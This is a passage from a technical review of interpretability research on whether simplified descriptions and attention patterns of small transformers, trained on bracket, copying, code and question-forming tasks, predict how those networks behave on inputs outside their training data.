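The network could evidently find the right symbol in longer strings but couldn't count how many times it had written that symbol. Cheng estimates that stopping accounts for the failures in 13% of cases. Supplying the correct length made little difference on most of the other tasks.

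These results are a weaker challenge to the conjecture than they first appear, because the generated programs turn a whole input into a whole output of the same length, while the conjecture requires a short program for choosing the next token. To write the tenth symbol of an answer, the network must find the part of the input that symbol depends on, and the distance back to that part changes with the length of the input. RASP-L restricts arithmetic on positions for this reason, so a short program like Cheng's may have no short next-token version.

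The simplest generated task shows the difference. Its program has a single term, which returns the input unchanged. A transformer that writes one token at a time must therefore copy a random string of zeros and ones, which is full of repeated runs. Zhou and colleagues had already classed copying with repeated tokens as a task that should not generalize, so failure here agrees with the conjecture. Cheng acknowledges that Zhou and colleagues wrote next-token programs by hand and that the automatic procedure could not produce such programs.

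To test whether repeated symbols caused the failures, Cheng also inserted distinct English words into the strings as markers. If lookups failed only because they found several matches, the markers should have helped, but accuracy hardly changed. Other obstacles probably contributed, though the networks may not have learned to use the markers.

The thesis is unclear about the training lengths. It gives them as 21 to 30, but its discussion of the results treats lengths of up to 20 as familiar and reports accuracy near zero at 21 to 30. If the networks failed at their training lengths, they hadn't learned the tasks and the conjecture wouldn't apply to them. Cheng also used the same training settings throughout, whereas Zhou and colleagues adjusted theirs for each task. The code for comparing positions lets a program use later symbols as well as earlier ones, which RASP-L does not allow.

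A fairer test would be to generate next-token programs directly, then train several networks on each task over a wide range of lengths. Researchers would not have to choose tasks by hand, and the conjecture's predictions would stay the same.

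## Simplified descriptions that fail outside the training data

Huang and colleagues tested simplified networks fitted only to short inputs, but only for original networks already known to fail on longer ones. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison for networks that handle many new inputs well.

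To understand a network, researchers often plot a few dimensions of its activations, or sort the activations into groups, and infer an algorithm from what they see. Friedman and colleagues put such simplifications back into the network to produce a simplified proxy, a copy that uses a simpler, interpretable version of some representation. A proxy can process any string, so they could check whether its outputs still matched the original's on unfamiliar strings.

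### The network and its algorithm

Two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer were trained to predict each next symbol in 200,000 balanced strings of brackets. The strings used 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. The transformers were scored only on closing brackets at least ten positions after their matching opening brackets, where they had to look back to find the right type.

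The trained networks resembled an algorithm that other researchers had written by hand:

1. **Computing depth.** The first head averages over the string so far, with opening brackets counting as positive and closing brackets as negative. The average is the current depth divided by the number of tokens, and the feed-forward layer converts it into a representation of the depth.
2. **Matching.** The second head attends to the latest opening bracket at the current depth, which is the one that must close next.

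After "[(){}", for example, the depth is 1. The most recent opening bracket at depth 1 is "[", so the next closing bracket has to be "]".

Plots of the second head suggest that the direction of its query and key vectors encodes depth and that their length grows with position. Among the keys that point the same way as a query, the latest therefore scores highest. Another dimension separates odd depths from even ones. Every bracket changes the depth by one, so two positions at the same depth are always an even number of steps apart.

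### Three simplifications

Friedman and colleagues simplified only the second head, in three ways:

- **Projection.** They collected keys and queries from 1,000 training strings, found the directions in which these vary most, and kept the first few of the 32 dimensions.
- **Clustering.** They sorted the same keys and queries into groups and replaced each vector with the center of the nearest group.
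- **One-target attention.** They gave all the attention to the position with the highest score. This requires no data.

They measured agreement by how often the proxy and the original predicted the same bracket, and by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their attention patterns. The divergence is zero when the patterns are identical and greatest when no position receives attention in both.

The test sets differed in structure. A string's structure is its pattern of opening and closing brackets, regardless of type, so "()[]" and "{}()" have the same structure. Some test strings reused structures from the training set but with different bracket types, some had new structures, and some were nested up to 20 levels deep.

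| Test strings | Accuracy of the original | Projection and clustering | One-target attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen structures | Perfect | Close agreement | Close agreement |
| Unseen structures | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the original | Close agreement |
| Deeper than ten | About 75% | Clearly worse than the original | Slightly better than the original |

On seen structures, a projection onto four dimensions gave the same prediction as the original network nearly 100% of the time. On unseen structures, it often disagreed with the network, which was almost always right, so someone who trusted the projection would have predicted failures that didn't happen. Clustering was misleading in the same way. One-target attention led to the opposite error, predicting more success on deep strings than the network achieved. Similarly, automata extracted from recurrent networks stayed correct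 on strings where the networks drifted into error.

Only the third test set is strictly out of domain. The training distribution itself normally produces unseen structures, because structures rarely repeat. A string of 10 symbols has 42 possible structures, but a string of 30 symbols has about 9.7 million (before the depth limit removes a few). The strings with seen structures were therefore at most 30 symbols long. When Friedman and colleagues drew fresh strings from the training distribution, almost all had unseen structures, and the results were nearly identical to those for long strings with unseen structures.

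This makes the result for projection and clustering more worrying. These proxies failed on ordinary new strings from the training domain, and testing them on short, familiar structures hid the failure. The comparison also doesn't fully separate the effects of new structure and length, although the researchers tested strings of up to 32 symbols separately from longer ones.

### What the simplifications lost

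The projected and clustered versions seem to have kept coarse features of depth and lost finer ones. Suppose a head can detect only whether each depth is odd or even, and attends to the latest opening bracket whose depth matches the current one in that respect. It will find the correct bracket in every string nested at most two deep. But after "([{}]", the depth is 1, and the round and curly brackets both opened at odd depths. The head would attend to the curly one, which has already closed.

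The actual errors were similar. On short strings with unseen structures, the proxies' attention tended to land an even number of positions from the correct bracket, usually too early. *Position* (2026) recommends testing interpretations on inputs where the proposed mechanism still works but competing shortcuts fail. Unseen structures provide such a test because matching brackets by exact depth still works on them, while matching by whether the depth is odd or even often doesn't.

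At depths seen in training, an eight-dimensional projection even reproduced the original network's mistakes. When either network was wrong, it tended to attend to a bracket two levels too high or too low. But at depths 11 and 12, the original still did well while the projection did poorly.

In plots, the vectors for greater depths roughly continued the pattern of the shallower depths but lay closer together. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the network may separate them using additional directions that a projection fitted to depths of up to ten leaves out. Clustering has a more basic limitation, because if every center comes from depths of up to ten, the proxy has to treat depth 12 as one of those depths.

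This explanation is retrospective. Friedman and colleagues did not predict precisely where the greater depths would appear, and they say that doing so would require reverse-engineering the earlier layers.

One-target attention did better on deep strings for a different reason. The original attention sometimes gave the right bracket the highest score but spread too much weight over the other brackets. Suppose the right bracket is round and gets 40% of the attention, while two square brackets get 35% and 25%. The head's output then favors square by 60% to 40%. One-target attention puts all the weight on the round bracket, so the answer is round.

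*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that with a finite vocabulary, this dilution of attention eventually becomes unavoidable as inputs grow. A description that simplifies attention to a single target leaves out the dilution, so it is a poor guide to when dilution will cause errors.

One-target attention doesn't help when the highest score is in the wrong place. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) describes networks trained to pick the highest-priority item from sets of at most 16. In sets of thousands, neighboring priorities differ by less than the network's scoring errors, so the highest score can belong to the wrong item. Something similar probably happened with deep brackets. One-target attention was only slightly more accurate than the original, so in most of the original's errors the highest score was probably already in the wrong place.

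### What a head does and how it does it

A later study of almost the same network suggests that some descriptions hold up better than others. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) also trained two-layer transformers on 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep, then fitted probes to read the depth from the network's activations. The correlation between the probe's reading and the true depth was 0.67 on strings like those used for fitting. It fell to 0.18 when they fitted a probe on strings of up to 64 symbols and tested it on strings of at least 128, and to 0.38 when they fitted one on depths of up to four and tested it on depths of at least eight.

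These tests were outside the probe's domain but within the network's, because the network had trained on strings of up to 512 symbols and all ten depths. The network remained at least 99.4% accurate, and its second layer still gave nearly all its attention to the matching bracket. "This head attends to the latest unmatched bracket" therefore remained a good description even where the fitted account of how the activations encode depth failed.

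Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the directions they had identified were enough for matching. Removing them from the queries and keys lowered attention to the correct bracket by 0.78 to 0.89, out of a possible 1. Keeping only those directions also harmed matching, so they were necessary but not sufficient. This fits the failure of the low-dimensional projections.

The description that held up implies that the network will match brackets at any depth, but Friedman and colleagues' networks got about a quarter of their deep test cases wrong. Predicting those errors requires knowing in detail how the head finds its target. A head's role can also change, though in Li and colleagues' bracket classifiers, heads that tracked nesting violations on familiar strings still did so on new ones 77% of the time.

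### Predicting the next character of code

To see whether the problem also appears in less artificial tasks, Friedman and colleagues trained larger transformers, with four layers of four heads each, to predict the next character of Java functions. The training functions had brackets nested at most three deep. The tests used more deeply nested Java functions, and functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go.

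They simplified one head at a time by projection and measured how often the network still made the original's prediction when that prediction was correct. Agreement was statistically significantly lower for the unfamiliar languages than for Java at every number of dimensions they tried. Because they considered only correct predictions, every disagreement was an error by the proxy, so this measure can detect when a proxy underestimates the network's accuracy but not when it overestimates it.

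The gap was small for spaces and Java keywords, which are often predictable from nearby characters. It was larger for closing brackets and largest for words that had appeared earlier in the function. One attention head accounted for much of the gap on repeated words. Projecting its queries and keys from 64 dimensions to 16 reduced agreement on these words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unfamiliar language.

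This head behaved like an induction head, and its lookup apparently relied more on the discarded dimensions in a new language. But the 75% agreement rate in Java was already a sign that 16 dimensions didn't describe this head well. There was no such sign for the four-dimensional bracket proxy on seen structures.

More deeply nested Java produced no noticeable gap. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in real code, the surrounding text helps indicate the next bracket, so the network depends less on precise matching. When they assigned bracket types at random and added more types, the gap grew somewhat, which supports this explanation.

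They also tried a task in which a network translates instructions such as "turn thrice" into a series of commands. In one version, "jump" appeared only by itself in training, and the tests combined it with other words. The network was about 99% accurate and the proxies showed no gap. Earlier work had found that networks that succeed at this represent "jump" much like other verbs, so a simplification fitted to those verbs would cover it too. The proxies did show a small but consistent gap on examples longer than any in training. A simplification may therefore be safer when new inputs produce familiar representations, though this is only one example.

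### Fitting the description to wider data

Friedman and colleagues expect that fitting the simplification to a wider range of inputs would help in some cases, such as by including deeper examples when clustering. It is less likely to help with unseen structures, because the 1,000 strings used for fitting already came from the same distribution. The more likely problem there is that projection keeps the directions that vary most, while a feature that varies little can still be essential for an answer.

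*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests refitting dictionaries on language models. A dictionary describes a model's activations as combinations of a few learned directions, called features. New kinds of text change which directions the model uses most, so a dictionary fitted to ordinary text no longer matches those directions.

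Their method first rotates the dictionary towards the newly active directions and then refits it, using about 2,000 activation vectors from the new text. To evaluate a dictionary, they removed the 32 features it ranked as most important and measured how far the model's score for its answer fell. A larger fall means that the dictionary had identified features that matter more. For GPT-2 on prompts designed to provoke false statements, the results were:

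| Dictionary | Normalized fall in score |
|---|---|
| Fitted to ordinary text | 0.74 |
| Rotated only | 0.44 |
| Refitted only | 0.85 |
| Rotated, then refitted | 0.96 |
| Trained from scratch on the new prompts | 0.53 |

New data can therefore improve a description, but the result depends on the fitting method. Rotation alone aligned the dictionary perfectly with the most active directions but made it worse. On the much larger Llama 3.1, with a different type of dictionary, the full method raised the score only from 0.789 to 0.794.

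Refitting is also of limited use for advance predictions because someone has to run the network on some of the new inputs to collect activations, although their correct answers aren't needed. A small sample might be enough to describe the rest of a new domain. But when the new inputs are deeper or longer, a description refitted on inputs up to depth 20 might also fail at depth 30.

### Looking beyond matching outputs

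Another response is to avoid fitting to data, but this isn't enough by itself. One-target attention used no data and still overestimated the network.

A description fitted to data can also reproduce every output in the domain by a different mechanism from the network's. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives an example in which the original network replaces each number in a list with its absolute value. A transcoder, a substitute layer trained to use as few features as possible, learns to reproduce the network's outputs. If one input, a list beginning 1, 1, 1 followed by zeros, occurs often enough in the training data, the transcoder learns a special feature for it. The transcoder then uses that one feature in place of three, although the original network processes this input like any other.

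As an example with invented numbers, suppose the special feature adds the first three entries, subtracts 2, and writes any positive result in all three places. For 1, 1, 1 it correctly writes 1, 1, 1. For 2, 2, 2, which is outside the training range of −1 to 1, it writes 4, 4, 4. If no other feature is active, the transcoder's output is twice the correct value.

Olah also shows how to detect the difference without leaving the training domain. If the first entry rises slightly from 1, only the first output of the original changes, but the special feature changes all three outputs. Penalizing such differences during training removed the special feature in a toy example, though Olah presents the results as preliminary.

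*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that interpretable substitutes for real language models are highly sensitive to deliberately chosen changes in the input. Rewording a text without changing its meaning can produce a different interpretation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests looking for a mathematical limit on how far a substitute's internal computation can differ from the original model's when their outputs match closely.

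Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that substitutes such as transcoders make it hard to predict a model's behavior on a new distribution, because they compute differently from the model. They instead split each of the model's weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the original. They train the pieces so that any one input needs only a few of them, and removing any combination of the others does little harm, even one chosen to do the most damage. They applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and used the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

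Splitting the weights into pieces avoids one problem with projection, because the pieces together still contain everything in the original weights. But the method learns from text which pieces matter for which inputs, so a piece that seems unnecessary throughout that text could still matter elsewhere. Researchers could check by removing all such pieces and comparing the reduced model with the full model on a new kind of text, as Friedman and colleagues did with their proxies.

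Researchers can also check whether a known mechanism is still working on each new input. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, did this for five language tasks. In one, a model has to say whether an item's price is between two amounts, and the new inputs replace the dollar sign with a lira sign. For each new input, they took the activations that should carry the key information and copied them into runs on familiar inputs that the model had answered correctly. If the model then gave the same answer as it had on the new input, the mechanism was probably still working, and they predicted that the answer was correct.

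On unfamiliar inputs, this check distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the model's confidence or probes of other activations. It improved on earlier methods by an average of 13.84% on a standard measure of how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Unlike a simplified proxy, it needs the model's activations and answer for every new input, so it can flag a doubtful answer but can't predict where errors will begin.

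## Predicting from attention patterns which rule a network will follow

Friedman and colleagues found that a simplified proxy often fails to match a network's output on new inputs. An easier task is to predict only which of a few possible rules the network will follow outside its training domain, rather than each output. Li and colleagues, whose bracket classifiers appeared in the first section, tried this with hundreds of transformers, using only their attention patterns on familiar inputs. They first released the study in July 2025 and revised it in 2026.

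### Two rules that fit the same data

Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers to accept balanced strings and reject all others. The strings had up to 40 symbols and one type of bracket. Half of the 200,000 training strings were balanced. In the other half, the numbers of opening and closing brackets always differed. Two rules therefore classify every training string correctly:

- Equal count: accept a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets.
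- Nesting: accept a string if the two numbers are equal and at no point have more brackets closed than opened.

The equal-count rule accepts "())(" because it has two brackets of each kind, but the nesting rule rejects it because the third symbol closes a bracket that was never opened. The out-of-domain test used only strings with equal counts but incorrect nesting. All of them should be rejected, so a network that follows the equal-count rule scores 0% and one that follows the nesting rule scores 100%.

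All 270 networks were at least 99% accurate on new in-domain strings. Out of domain, 66 scored exactly 0% and 28 scored at least 90%, including three that scored 100%. The networks differed in number of layers (one, two or three), number of attention heads, random seed and weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights during training. In some cases, changing only the starting weights or the order of the training data changed out-of-domain accuracy by more than 90 percentage points.

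Scores depended heavily on the number of layers. Of the 66 networks that scored 0%, 61 had one layer and none had two. Scores varied most among the three-layer networks. LSTMs trained on the same task all scored above 60%.

### A shortcut that in-domain tests miss

Eighteen of the one-layer networks followed neither rule. They accepted strings that started with an opening bracket and rejected the rest. They scored about 55%, close to what guessing would give, but their answers were almost identical to one another's.

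The makeup of the test set explains the score. Half of all equal-count strings start with a closing bracket. At a length of 20, which is typical here, one in 11 of these strings is balanced, and every balanced string starts with an opening bracket. Removing the balanced strings raises the share that start with a closing bracket to 55%.

These networks can't be using only the first symbol, because that rule alone would accept half of the unbalanced training strings and reach only 75% accuracy in-domain. Li and colleagues conclude that the networks also contain other procedures that work in-domain but that the shortcut overrides on the test strings.

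One rule that would produce this behavior is "accept if the counts are equal and the first bracket is an opening one". Every equal-count string in training was balanced, so the condition on the first bracket never changed an answer there. In the test, every string has equal counts, so the rule's answer depends only on the first bracket. No test on in-domain strings, however large, could distinguish this rule from the equal-count rule.

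All 18 networks came from the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay. The 60 trained with weight decay all learned equal count. In the checkpoints Li and colleagues saved, most one-layer networks appeared to pass through a phase in which the first symbol determined their out-of-domain answers. The researchers think the shortcut is left over from that phase, and that weight decay removes it because it isn't necessary in-domain.

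### Heads that track violations

To forecast the rule, Li and colleagues looked at where each attention head directs its attention from the token that marks the end of the string. They call a position a violation if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. In "())(((", only the third position is one:

| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened minus closed | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
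| Violation | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |

They found two kinds of head that track violations. A violation-detecting head attends more to violations than to other positions, so here it attends mainly to the third bracket. A sign-matching head attends more to violations if the last bracket is a violation, and more to the other positions if it isn't. Here it isn't, so the head attends mainly to the other five brackets. In "())())", the last bracket is a violation, so the head would attend more to the third, fifth and sixth brackets.

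A head had to show its pattern on at least 80% of the strings that contained both violations and other positions. Both example strings have unequal counts, so they belong to the training domain. Researchers can therefore classify the heads without running the network on any out-of-domain string.

### How well the heads forecast the rule

Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with at least one such head scored above 50% out of domain, which Li and colleagues counted as following the nesting rule. The absence of such a head was less informative, because only 68% of the nesting networks had one. A network can also check nesting with nearly uniform attention, by averaging over the string as some of the bracket networks described earlier do. Classifying heads by their attention on the test strings gave lower figures, 94% and 53%.

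The 96% overstates the success of the prediction because nesting was common in this group. Only 2% of the two-layer networks scored below 20%. A fairer measure is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. Guessing would give 50%.

Li and colleagues calculated this for networks they had not used to fit the predictors. In one test, they fitted each predictor to 150 randomly chosen networks and applied it to the other 120. In a harder test, they held out all 30 networks that shared a particular number of layers and weight decay strength. They could score only the six of nine combinations that contained both kinds of network.

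| Predictor | Random networks held out | Whole combination held out |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Layers, heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When similar networks are available for comparison, a network's training settings alone predict its rule better than its attention patterns do. But the settings are almost useless when their combination is unfamiliar, while the attention patterns still carry some information.

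The general statistics include measures such as the share of attention on the last tenth of the string and the size of the largest weight. They do not measure nesting, but they predicted the rule slightly better than the heads did. Identifying a head that tracks violations therefore gave an understandable reason for the forecast but did not make it more accurate.

These figures are close to advance predictions for the held-out networks, because the predictors used only those networks' in-domain attention. However, the researchers knew how the population behaved out of domain when they chose the type of head, and the reported tests don't show whether they would have chosen the same type without that knowledge.

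The timing of the analysis could also matter, because networks that settled on the nesting rule often did so long after they had reached high accuracy in the training domain. Someone who examined a network as soon as that accuracy reached 99% might predict a rule that the network would later stop following.

### Networks that form questions

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 transformers that turn English statements into yes-or-no questions. Each had six layers and about 19 million parameters. The models differed almost only in their random seeds, so differences in training settings can't explain the results.

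English forms such a question by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. In the training data, this was always the first auxiliary in the sentence, as in "The dog does chase the cats that do sleep". In the test sentences, a different auxiliary came first, so moving the main auxiliary and moving the first one gave different results. Given "The dog that doesn't bark does sleep", a network that moves the main auxiliary produces "Does the dog that doesn't bark sleep?", while one that moves the first auxiliary starts with "Doesn't".

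The researchers looked in the first three layers of each network for a head that attends to the main auxiliary when the network is about to write the question. The head had to give the auxiliary more than 20% of its attention in at least 80% of in-domain sentences. Fifty-nine of the 79 networks had such a head.

Of the networks with such a head, 76% reportedly favored the main auxiliary on the test sentences. The reported figures imply that about 8 of the 20 networks without one did too. The head is therefore informative, but much less so than the 76% alone suggests, because about two-thirds of all the networks favored the main auxiliary. On the ranking measure, the head scored 0.76.

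The in-domain sentences can't show whether this head attends to the main auxiliary or just the first one, because the main auxiliary comes first in all of them. The attention pattern has some predictive value even though its interpretation is uncertain.

### Disabling a head can improve the behavior it predicts

If a head helps a network apply the nesting rule, disabling it should make the network worse at rejecting badly nested strings. Li and colleagues tested this by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Accuracy on the test strings fell, as expected, in networks with violation-detecting heads, but it rose in networks with sign-matching heads, although both kinds of head were about equally associated with the nesting rule. Disabling one head at a time had similar but weaker effects, and so did replacing each head's attention with its average pattern.

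The definition of a sign-matching head suggests why disabling it might help. All the test strings have equal counts, so the last bracket is never a violation. In every test string, the head should therefore direct attention away from violations, which are the evidence the network needs.

In an invented example, a network rejects a string when more than 20% of a head's attention falls on violations. One of the four brackets in "())(" is a violation. If a sign-matching head gives 90% of its attention to the other three, only 10% falls on the violation, and the network wrongly accepts the string. Disabling the head by spreading its attention equally raises the violation's share to 25%, and the network correctly rejects the string. Disabling a head could therefore improve the same behavior that its presence predicts. The head would do no harm in training, where every unbalanced string has unequal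 numbers of opening and closing brackets and can be rejected on that basis.

The same head can still be a sign that the network has learned nesting. The network must locate violations before the head can direct attention away from them, and other components can use those locations to reject the string. The head's attention pattern and the network's use of the rule would then both depend on the locations, but the head would not help apply the rule.

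Li and colleagues suggest that these heads are either a side effect of learning the nesting rule or useful components that malfunction on new data. They reject the idea that the heads are leftovers from early training like the first-symbol shortcut, because weight decay made sign-matching heads more common.

The surprising ablation result came from classifying heads by their attention on the test strings. When the researchers instead classified heads by their attention on in-domain strings, disabling either kind of head tended to lower out-of-domain accuracy. Some heads must therefore have behaved differently on in-domain and test strings, and the heads used for the forecasts were mostly helpful.

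The question-forming networks provide the stronger evidence that an attention head can predict which rule a network will follow without helping the network follow it. Disabling the predictive heads in these networks changed average out-of-domain accuracy by less than one percentage point and left in-domain accuracy perfect.

Making attention equal in the bracket networks also reduced in-domain accuracy by only 0.5% on average. The effects of this ablation inside and outside the domain correlated at 0.24. Li and colleagues propose that the networks contain backup circuits that compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones.

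Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation. With equal attention, a network can still calculate what share of the brackets are opening ones, which is enough to classify every in-domain string but not the test strings, where that share is always one half.

### Whether a forecast needs a causal mechanism

In an earlier workshop paper on the same bracket task, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) challenged the view that only causal interventions can explain a model's behavior. In the full study, Li and colleagues defend prediction as a goal in itself. They call their approach instrumentalist, after the position in philosophy of science that a theory should make accurate predictions, whether or not the things it describes are real. They compare it to twin studies in genetics, which can reveal inherited differences without identifying what each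 gene does. Editing a single gene may be less informative, because it can disrupt unrelated processes.

The opposing view is that a correlation can't be trusted once conditions change. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out that two things may vary together because something else causes both. A predictor that relies on such a correlation could fail if the common cause behaves differently. They argue that success on one dataset justifies a wider conclusion only if the evidence rules out other explanations that fit the data equally well.

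The results for the bracket networks partly support this concern. The score for the violation-tracking heads fell from 0.85 to 0.73 when the researchers held out a whole combination of training settings, so some of the heads' apparent predictive power may have come from those settings. But 0.73 is still well above chance, and the question-forming networks all shared the same settings, so a common cause in the settings can't explain the whole association. A common cause inside the network, such as an early layer that computes depth, wouldn't necessarily make the forecast unreliable, because the head and the rule might both still depend on it.

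The best experimental support for the causal view comes from Huang and colleagues, who checked whether known mechanisms in language models were still working on unfamiliar prompts. In the task about prices, when the prompts used dollar signs, a probe of the activations at the end of the prompt scored 0.955 at ranking right answers above wrong ones, compared with 0.907 for their check. When a lira sign replaced the dollar sign, the probe fell to 0.627 and the check only to 0.856, so choosing a method by its in-domain score would have meant choosing the one that did worse on the unfamiliar prompts.

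Across ten kinds of change in the prompts, the causal check did best in eight. Huang and colleagues argue that only the features a model uses to reach its answer can reliably indicate whether the answer is right. Their own results complicate this in two ways:

- In the price task, a probe of the activations that play the causal role also fell sharply, from 0.955 to 0.693. Knowing where the mechanism is was less useful than intervening to see whether it still worked.
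- Some activations in early layers had strong effects on the answer but were poor predictors of errors. The model probably computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right.

The check also did worse than the model's own confidence on longer prompts in an instruction-following task, scoring 0.860 against 0.931. Of the ten changes, only this one was defined as an increase in length.

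These findings don't directly contradict those of Li and colleagues, because the two studies predict different things. Huang and colleagues predict whether one model's answer to a particular prompt is right, and they need to run the model on that prompt. Li and colleagues predict which rule a whole network will follow, without running it on any new input. Huang and colleagues also didn't compare their method with a correlation across many separately trained models.

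Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, give another reason for caution about reading activations without intervening. They asked AI agents to predict whether a specific edit to a prompt would change a language model's behavior. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations. None of the tools improved the predictions. The tools' output usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never the causal link between them, so the agents had to guess it. Li and colleagues had calibrated their attention readings against the known behavior of many models, but nobody had done this for the tools' readings.

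Lee and colleagues compare common interpretability methods by whether they produce falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims, and rate attention as failing all three standards. The forecasts for held-out networks are evidence that attention can be predictive, at least in small transformers. The ablation results better support a narrower criticism, that an attention pattern doesn't establish what a head contributes.

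Requiring a causal test would not solve the problem either because, as Joshi and colleagues stress, an intervention shows only what happens under the conditions tested. In the bracket networks, a causal test on familiar strings would have suggested that attention hardly mattered, but a correlation found on the same strings was useful for predicting how the networks would handle new ones.

### What one network can't supply

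The forecasts depend on a population of networks whose out-of-domain behavior researchers have already measured. A researcher with a single network could find a violation-detecting head and reasonably suspect that the network follows the nesting rule, but couldn't tell from that network alone how often such a suspicion is right. By contrast, Gao and colleagues needed only one network's circuit to predict that long nested lists would cause errors.

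Training a population of networks is practical when they are small. The bracket transformers had between 53,000 and 153,000 parameters, and training all of them, along with the LSTMs, took about 25 hours on a modern graphics processor. But calibrating the forecast also requires out-of-domain strings, and it would be easier to run the original network on those. The method becomes useful when a pattern found in one population also holds for networks or inputs that nobody has tested.

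In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for in-domain measurements of small image classifiers, trained on ten classes, that predicted how useful the networks' features would be for classifying new kinds of object. They compare this approach to using cholesterol as a warning of heart disease before anyone understood the biology. Two measurements of how the images of each class spread out in the last hidden layer worked well. Networks that compressed each class too much tended to do worse on new classes.

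They then applied these measurements to larger, publicly available networks that others had trained. Each design came with an older and a newer set of weights, and the newer set was always more accurate in-domain. When both measurements predicted that the same set would do better on new classes, the prediction was correct in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing the set with higher in-domain accuracy was correct only 37% of the time.

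The measurements favored the older weights for all but one of the designs in these comparisons. The published scores imply that always choosing the older weights would have been right 67% of the time, so the measurements improved only slightly on that simple rule, although nobody had an obvious reason to adopt it beforehand. For three vision transformers, the measurements were right in only 12 of 27 comparisons. They also didn't carry over to distorted pictures of familiar classes, where in-domain accuracy was the best predictor.
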